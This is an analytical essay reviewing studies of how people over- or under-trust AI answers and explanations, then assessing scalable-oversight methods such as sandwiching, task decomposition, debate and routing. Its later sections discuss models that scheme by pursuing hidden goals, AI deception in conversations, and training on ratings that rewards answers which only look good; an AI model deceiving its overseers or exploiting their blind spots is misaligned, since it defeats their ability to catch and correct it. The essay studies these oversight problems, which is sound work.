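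When people used AI, the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared. High scorers overestimated themselves too, so this doesn't mean that low scorers had gained insight. Scores may also depend less on each person's own skill when everyone can take answers from the same system.

People who reported more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that such knowledge may be too technical to help people use AI well. But the study measured this knowledge with a questionnaire, which may partly have picked out people who rate themselves highly on everything.

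That research didn't vary whether people saw the AI's reasoning. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) varied this with 559 people and ten LSAT problems. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, some saw the answer with a summary of its reasoning, and some saw the full reasoning before the answer. The AI was right on five of the ten problems.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
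|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved correctly | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| People's own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Sensitivity (0.5 = guessing) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised trust (p = 0.011) without raising accuracy. This is the study's cleanest comparison because both groups used GPT-5, and it is fairly precise. The published standard deviations suggest that the effect of summaries on accuracy could range from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 2.

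The poor result with full reasoning is harder to interpret. GPT-5's full reasoning isn't available, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b for this group. They chose problems on which both models had the same score, but the two may have written differently or made different mistakes. People in this group also had to press a button to see the answer and could move on without doing so. The length of the reasoning, the model's style and the hidden answer could each have lowered the scores.

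People who saw the AI's full reasoning solved fewer problems than people who saw only its answers, but they didn't notice. Both groups gave almost the same estimate of their own performance (7.91 and 7.92), so those who saw the reasoning overestimated themselves more. Fernandes and colleagues say that the reasoning inflated people's confidence in their performance, but people's estimates were no higher when they saw it.

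As in the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Nobody told the participants that the AI would get half the questions wrong, so someone who expected it to do as well as usual could reasonably have guessed that it got eight out of ten right.

Low sensitivity is more worrying, because a wrong guess about the AI's average can't explain it. People were more confident in one of their right answers than in one of their wrong ones only 56% to 59% of the time, and the displays did not differ significantly. On a 100-point scale, their average confidence was only about 5 to 7 points higher when they were right. The reasoning therefore did little to help people decide which answers to have someone else check.

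People who said they often plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when they use AI overestimated themselves slightly more than others did. The correlations were at most 0.18, but they don't support using such a questionnaire to decide who can work unsupervised.

### When overconfidence leads people to reject advice

People who overestimate their ability may also refuse help they need. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions and advice from an AI. Like the self-rated experts in the study of financial advice, those who had overestimated their performance relied on the AI significantly less than others.

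This fits with the LSAT studies if we separate two kinds of overconfidence. Someone who overrates her own unaided answer will tend to keep it when the AI disagrees, while someone who overrates an answer she reached with the AI has no reason to check it further. The same novice could dismiss advice on a subject she thinks she knows and accept a polished explanation on one she doesn't.

Judging one's own ability accurately wasn't enough for good reliance either. In a study by He and colleagues, people who underestimated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately than people who judged themselves accurately. Low self-confidence may have made them more willing to take good advice, but it could be dangerous with a less accurate AI.

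### Medical students who changed their minds

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that explanations helped overconfident novices the most and did the most harm to competent students who were unsure of themselves. If so, explanations can take away the advantage of knowing more when people doubt their own knowledge.

In one study, 257 medical students chose drugs for 15 patients each. For every patient, students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Half the students also saw an explanation. GPT-4o recommended the correct drug about 73% of the time. When it was right, explanations raised the average probability students assigned to the correct drug from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, explanations lowered that probability from 14.3% to 9.4%.

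The researchers' model shows why stubbornness can protect people. It assumes that the AI is right with probability μ and, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of the other four drugs. The student should then multiply the odds of the recommended drug against any other drug by

μ ÷ [(1 − μ) ÷ 4]

If μ is 73%, this is about 11. If an explanation makes the AI seem 90% accurate, this rises to 36. The next table applies the formula to three hypothetical students who divide their remaining points evenly, and shows the probability each gives to the correct drug.

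| Student's first view and the AI's advice | Before advice | AI seems 73% accurate | AI seems 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sure of the right drug, AI wrong | 95% | 85% | 66% |
| 50% sure of the right drug, AI wrong | 50% | 22% | 9% |
| 95% sure of a wrong drug, AI right | 1% | 12% | 31% |

Confidence protects people from bad advice only to the extent that they are confident about the right things. The student who is 95% sure of the right drug still prefers it after wrong advice, even with a persuasive explanation, while the less certain student abandons it. But a student who starts out sure of a wrong drug also resists changing her mind, so she needs the most persuading when the AI is right.

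The real students were much less stubborn than this. When they first favored the right drug and the AI then recommended a wrong one, they ended up giving the right drug an average probability of only 35.7% if the AI gave no explanation and 21.3% if it gave one. A recommendation alone was enough to make many of them give up a correct answer.

### How far to trust the result on competence and confidence

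Khanna and colleagues split the students at the median twice, once by the accuracy of their first answers ("competence") and once by how sure they were of those answers ("confidence"). The table shows how many percentage points explanations added to or took from the probability that students gave the correct drug. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the AI's 73% accuracy.

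| Students | AI right | AI wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competent, confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 |
| More competent, unsure | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
| Less competent, confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Less competent, unsure | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

The evidence is stronger for the large gain among confident but less competent students than for the small loss among competent but unsure students. Judging from the published standard errors, the net gain of 9.9 points has a standard error of about 2.2, although the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. The net loss of 0.7 points has a standard error of about 1.9, so the true effect could easily be a gain.

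When the AI was wrong, explanations also had less room to harm the less competent students. Without an explanation, the confident ones among them gave the correct drug an average probability of only 8.6%, so an explanation could have lowered that average by at most 8.6 points. Competent but unsure students averaged 22.4% without an explanation. When the AI was wrong, competence made no significant difference to how much explanations harmed students.

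The grouping makes this problem worse because it uses the same 15 cases as the results. A student who starts with the right answer on a case the AI gets wrong is more likely to count as competent, and she can also do worse on that case by switching to the AI's answer. It would have been better to group the students by the separate ten-question test they had taken beforehand.

The model also assumes that explanations are equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong. Khanna and colleagues did not measure this, and it may often be false, since Kayser and colleagues found that poor explanations of chest X-rays helped physicians notice the AI's errors. The researchers stress that students treated the explained AI as 88% accurate when it was right, but students treated it as 84% accurate without explanations, so most of this apparent overreliance was present even without explanations.

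Other figures in the preprint are inconsistent. The AI was right in 2,827 of the students' 3,855 decisions according to one table and 2,699 according to another. For the most competent quarter of students, the preprint reports a net loss of 2.0 points from explanations, but the effects it lists for them (+4.2 and −10.0) give a net gain of 0.4.

These problems matter because the researchers recommend showing explanations only to less competent physicians. They estimate that this would improve accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 if everyone saw explanations. But the 4.7 points apply only to the half of physicians who would see them. Averaged over everyone, the gain is about 2.3 points, so by these figures the recommended policy is worse than showing explanations to all. (The preprint's dollar estimates are also too low by a factor of 100. An improvement of 3.3 points on 500 million diagnoses,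 at $11,000 per error, is worth about $182 billion, not $1.82 billion.)

The preprint therefore supports the narrower conclusion that explanations made medical students follow both right and wrong recommendations more closely, as they did for laypeople in the dermatology study. It gives only weak evidence that competent people who doubt themselves do worse.

### Answering first

One common proposal is to have people answer before they see the AI's advice. He and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. So did making people wait for the advice or ask for it.

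But all of Khanna's students answered first, and many still gave up correct answers. In the dermatology study, answering first made no clear difference to final accuracy. A person who answers first can notice that she disagrees with the AI, but she can't tell from the disagreement which of them is right.

People may also need more than a button to encourage them to think for themselves first. In the 2026 LSAT study, the button that hid the AI's answer was meant to do this, but only 21% of that group described working out their own answer and comparing it with the AI's reasoning, while 29% of those who saw a summary did. Fernandes and colleagues suggest asking people what they think while the AI is still working, but they did not test this.

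### Feedback on one's own mistakes

He and colleagues tested a tutorial that showed people the correct answers to questions they had missed and explained why their choices were wrong. The tutorial made people's self-assessments more accurate. Those who had overestimated themselves then seemed to rely on the AI more appropriately, although the researchers describe this improvement as limited and not statistically significant.

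The tutorial showed people who had underestimated themselves that they were better than they had thought, but it made their reliance on the AI and their performance significantly worse. He and colleagues suspect that it made these participants feel superior to the AI. Correcting someone's view of her own ability can therefore do harm if she doesn't also learn how good the AI is.

Feedback may also change how people work without improving their self-knowledge. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a trial with 704 people, reports that people left less to an AI assistant when they received feedback designed to support metacognition. But the feedback did not make their predictions of their final test scores significantly more accurate, and their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better. On average, people in this trial underestimated themselves by between half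 a question and one question out of six, so overestimation is not universal.

### Passing a case to someone else

People can also avoid mistakes by declining to judge. In two experiments in *Knowing (not) to know*, experts made predictions and could delegate each one to an AI. Explanations of how the AI made its predictions made the experts' confidence match their performance more closely. This is an exception to the LSAT results, but the participants were experts and the explanations described a prediction model's logic, so a novice who reads a language model's argument may not get the same benefit.

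A novice is usually safer referring the case to a specialist. How much this helps depends on her sensitivity, or how well her confidence separates her correct judgments from her mistakes. Suppose she judges 100 AI answers, misjudges 38, and refers the 30 judgments she is least confident about. If her sensitivity is 0.59, as in the LSAT study, and her confidence follows bell curves, she will refer about 14 of her 38 mistakes. Choosing 30 cases at random would catch about 11. With a sensitivity of 0.75, she would catch about 19, or half.

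None of these studies tested whether novices refer the right cases to a specialist after they see an AI's reasoning. Until someone does, basing referral on features of the case as well as the person's confidence would be safer. For example, a clinic could tell patients to show a doctor any mole that has changed, regardless of the AI's output or how sure they feel.

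## What this means for supervising AI by breaking problems down

A patient who can't judge an AI's answer about a mole can ask a doctor. If AI systems come to outperform every specialist, nobody will be able to judge their answers. Developers already train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so raters who can't tell good answers from bad ones will reward answers that only look good. Scalable oversight is meant to prevent this, and one long-standing proposal is to break a judgment that is too hard for people into smaller ones they can make.

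### A model between non-experts and experts

Sandwiching, an experimental design that Cotra proposed in 2021, lets researchers study this problem with existing systems. They choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who grade the result at the end. The non-experts stand in for the people who may one day supervise systems more capable than anyone.

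In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in which answer keys replaced the experts. Participants chatted with an Anthropic model while answering two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set, MMLU, came mostly from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other, QuALITY, was about stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult.

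| Percentage right | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Each figure for participants is based on only four people. In each task, the researchers dropped a fifth person who beat the model without help, because the design requires people who know less than the model.

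People with the model did better than either did alone, but on MMLU this may not show successful supervision, because a simpler strategy would have given almost the same result. Each question had four options, so if people knew some answers and guessed the rest, a score of 57.2% means they knew about 43%. Suppose they answered those questions themselves and copied the model on the other 57%. If the model was right on 57.2% of the copied answers, they would have scored 75.6% without evaluating anything it wrote. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72.0%, a little below the actual 76.8%. On QuALITY, participants could ask the model for a quote and look for it in the story, which may explain the difference, though four people are too few to be sure.

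In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and suspected that participants had used the same strategy. On MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that questioning the model made participants less accurate. But the simple strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

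Some participants in the study by Bowman and colleagues invented their own way to break questions down. They asked the model separately whether each option was true or false, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether its answers were consistent. They also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Someone supervising a more capable system would not get that feedback.

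### The argument for decomposition

The case for supervising AI in this way rests on five premises:

1. A hard judgment divides into smaller ones.
2. A non-expert can make each of the smaller judgments.
3. Errors show up inside single steps.
4. People can tell which steps are beyond them.
5. Correct small judgments add up to a correct whole.

Some tasks do divide well. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a model split each question into about nine subtasks on average, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to online workers. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on questions that required web searches and by 25 points on QuALITY, but fell by 41.7 points on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. These results cover only 122 questions from eight sets, so each figure is uncertain. On QuALITY, the model also passed only 0.5% of the subtasks to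 people, so we can learn little about human judgment from that gain.

Splitting problems into subtasks did not help on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be deceiving someone, the model produced subtasks about gardening. It left out the question of whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so a person could answer every subtask correctly without considering it, and checking the subtasks could not reveal the mistake.

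Keeping the purpose of the task in view may not be a sufficient remedy. Shi and colleagues' system stated the overall objective and explained why each subtask mattered to it, but people who worked with its subtasks recognized 84.9% of unsafe plans for AI agents, while people working alone recognized 89.7%. Their accuracy on safe plans was higher, as we would expect if they had become more willing to approve plans. Like the study's other comparisons, this one is observational.

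### Pieces that still need an expert

Some pieces of a problem are as hard to judge as the whole. A layperson can confirm that a mole is uneven but can't say how much unevenness suggests cancer.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) predicts the same difficulty in AI safety research. It examines a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the work of making later systems safe. At each stage, people and agents would have to estimate the chance that the next system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. One subtask might be to decide how relevant an experiment on another model is to the new system. The researchers expect human experts to disagree about such questions.

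Breaking a problem down can help as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole. Whether the pieces are easier to judge in safety research is an open question. Even where they are, small error rates can add up. If a conclusion depends on nine pieces and a person judges each one correctly 95% of the time, she gets all nine right only 63% of the time, assuming her mistakes are independent. If she could judge the whole question with 70% accuracy, she would do better not to split it unless she could reach about 96% on each piece.

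### Gaps that no step contains

The third premise fails when the flaw lies between the steps, as in the proof that all horses are the same color, or in what they leave out, such as the melanoma missing from GPT-4's ranked list. In both cases, even a careful reader could approve every step.

Someone could add a final subtask to find what the others left out. This would at least direct attention to the gap, but it may take more expertise than all the other subtasks combined. Programmers who repaired code in parts sometimes noticed a missing case, but they already knew that the program was failing.

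### Which steps to pass on

People also need to recognize the pieces they can't judge, so that they can ask for help. On logic problems, people were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Looking things up can make this worse. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants checked long answers from GPT-4 online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, 19% of MMLU answers were wrong even when the combined vote of the four participants was as confident as the scale allowed.

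The model's confidence could replace the person's. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* sent a subtask to people whenever the model's confidence was below 0.8. This works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

### Correct pieces and a wrong total

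Even when every piece is correct, the fifth premise can fail if the pieces depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers, each providing evidence that a new system is not scheming. All ten may share an assumption about how AI systems work.

Suppose scheming is initially as likely as not, and each of ten papers reports a result that is three times as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. But if there is still a 10% chance that their shared assumption is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence and scheming remains as likely as not, the risk of scheming is about 5%. A reviewer could assess each paper correctly and still underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly 3,000 by treating the papers as independent.

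AI agents may make this problem worse because they share training data and methods, and reviewers share biases too. Training on human approval also tends to leave in place the errors that people miss. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few informative studies, which people could then check. There would then be fewer dependencies to account for. But this proposal is untested, and the paper is an argument, so it can't show how large the correlated errors would be in practice.

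### Splitting advice by type of evidence

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows how people respond when related judgments agree. Some people saw the AI's overall verdict along with two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. The researchers separately varied whether the verdicts came with explanations, so they could compare the effect of splitting the advice with the effect of explaining it.

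With splitting, people followed 74.7% of right advice, up from 69.8% (p = 0.004), but overrode only 35.8% of wrong advice, down from 41.9% (p = 0.040). Explanations raised acceptance of right advice by about as much, without significantly reducing how often people overrode wrong advice. Explanations therefore look safer, but the difference between the two effects on overriding is only about one standard error. Overall accuracy rose by 2.9 points with explanations (p = 0.025) and 2.2 points with splitting (p = 0.074).

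The effect of splitting came entirely from cars on which the two partial verdicts agreed.

| | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Verdicts agreed, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagreed, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Verdicts disagreed, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

The AI was right equally often in both groups, so agreement between its verdicts was no reason to trust it more. The verdicts also came from separate requests to the same model, which could have made the same mistake twice. People seem to have treated them as independent evidence, much as a careless reviewer might treat the ten papers. Disagreement had no effect, though it might have made people look more closely at the car.

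Participants who reported more expertise with cars overrode wrong advice more often (p = 0.025), but the paper doesn't report whether expertise changed the effect of splitting. Splitting an argument into steps might also affect people differently.

### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker model decides between them. Each system can win by exposing the weakest point in the other's case. An opponent could object that the horse proof fails for two horses, for example. The judge would then have to check one small case instead of finding the flaw herself.

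Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. According to a review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. The judges' only handicap was not having seen the text, and accurate quotes can make up for that more easily than for a lack of medical training.

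Khan and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer. More skilled consultants made judges less accurate, whereas greater skill in debate improved accuracy. The consultancy result matters for displayed reasoning because a one-sided explanation resembles consultancy more than debate.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker AI models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics and science. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but on most other tasks it helped little or not at all. When a consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. They were much better at rejecting a wrong choice in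 a debate. None of the judges was human, so these results may not apply to people.

More recently, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The topics were unfamiliar, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

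The debates therefore seem to have corrected some false beliefs, but they did not make non-experts reliable judges. The percentages are consistent with samples of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. At those sizes, the debate group's 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above guessing, and the two groups' final scores differ by only about 1.2 standard errors. The best result, 65.3%, came from a weighted combination of several people's votes.

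In their first study, Recchia and colleagues tried a simpler arrangement, showing some participants a model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. This improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

### Sending each question to whoever is more reliable

With routing, people don't have to judge an AI's reasoning. A rule sends each question or step to a person or a model, whichever seems more likely to be right.

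Shi and colleagues found that groups of three online workers were right on 62.5% of the questions and an AI model on 65.3%, but they often failed on different ones, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right on 78.0%. The researchers then tested rules based on how confident the people and the models were, in 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than using only the people's answers or only the AI's, whichever were more accurate.

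The problem was that confidence did not identify the questions people would get right and the AI would get wrong. AI help can make this worse. People who worked with the model's subtasks became less likely to correct its errors, yet the rule selected their answers more often because they had become more confident. Routing did succeed in Jain's fact-checking experiment, but that covered only one kind of task. Sending difficult questions to specialists might also work better, but Shi and colleagues studied only online workers.

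These approaches ask for different kinds of knowledge. The table also includes showing evidence without a verdict, which helped crowdworkers check difficult claims.

| Approach | What the person has to judge | What else has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the problem | Each piece they receive | The pieces must cover the whole question |
| Debate | The disputed point | The opponent must find the flaw and explain it |
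| Routing | The questions or steps sent to them | Something must predict who will be right |
| Evidence without a verdict | What the sources imply | The system must find the right sources |

A non-expert probably needs the least knowledge to judge a debate when the disputed point is easy to check, as with the two horses. When the dispute is about how much an uneven mole matters, she needs the same knowledge as before. Routing requires nothing new from her, but someone has to collect questions with known answers to train and test the routing rule, which usually takes experts.

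### When the best experts are novices

Suppose an AI system were as far ahead of the best physician in medical knowledge as she is of a patient. Sandwiching would no longer have experts who could grade the results. The physician would be in the position of the laypeople in the studies above, and some of the findings about them might apply to her.

The problems most likely to carry over are those that arise when people can't test an explanation. Laypeople judging moles followed explanations for both right and wrong diagnoses. Readers often overlooked missing steps, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had made a mistake. The tutors are a small example of what to expect, because they were no better than crowdworkers at judging praise and GPT-4's written reasoning misled them nearly as often.

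Experts have habits that novices lack, however, and these may still help them at the limits of their knowledge. The mathematicians who refereed AI proofs noticed that one solution's citations did not support its claim about matroids, although they could neither prove nor refute the claim. A layperson would probably have missed this. An expert may therefore spot an unsupported step even when she can't tell whether it is true. She can also use tools such as formal verification, or design an experiment to test the answer.

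In other respects, an expert could be worse off than today's novices. A tenant who can't judge a legal argument can ask a lawyer or look up the decision, but nobody would have the knowledge that the physician lacked. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might rely on concepts that no human can follow. Experts may also make the opposite mistake from novices, rejecting correct answers that contradict what they believe, as confident people did with financial advice.

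Some evidence exists on what happens as the gap widens, but it comes from AI models supervising other models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied four games, including a debate. According to a summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but supervision succeeded less often in every game as the supervised system became stronger. These success rates can't be applied directly to people, because the differences between a physician and a superhuman system aren't the same as those between a weaker and a stronger model.

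Researchers could test part of the inference now by putting experts in the non-experts' position. Mathematicians could judge AI proofs outside their own fields that only a few specialists can grade, while students judge easier proofs that are equally far beyond them. Both groups would judge proofs with and without decomposition. If the mathematicians caught more of the errors, that would suggest that general checking habits help even when people lack the relevant knowledge. If both groups missed the same kinds of errors, the studies of novices would be a better guide to how well experts will do.
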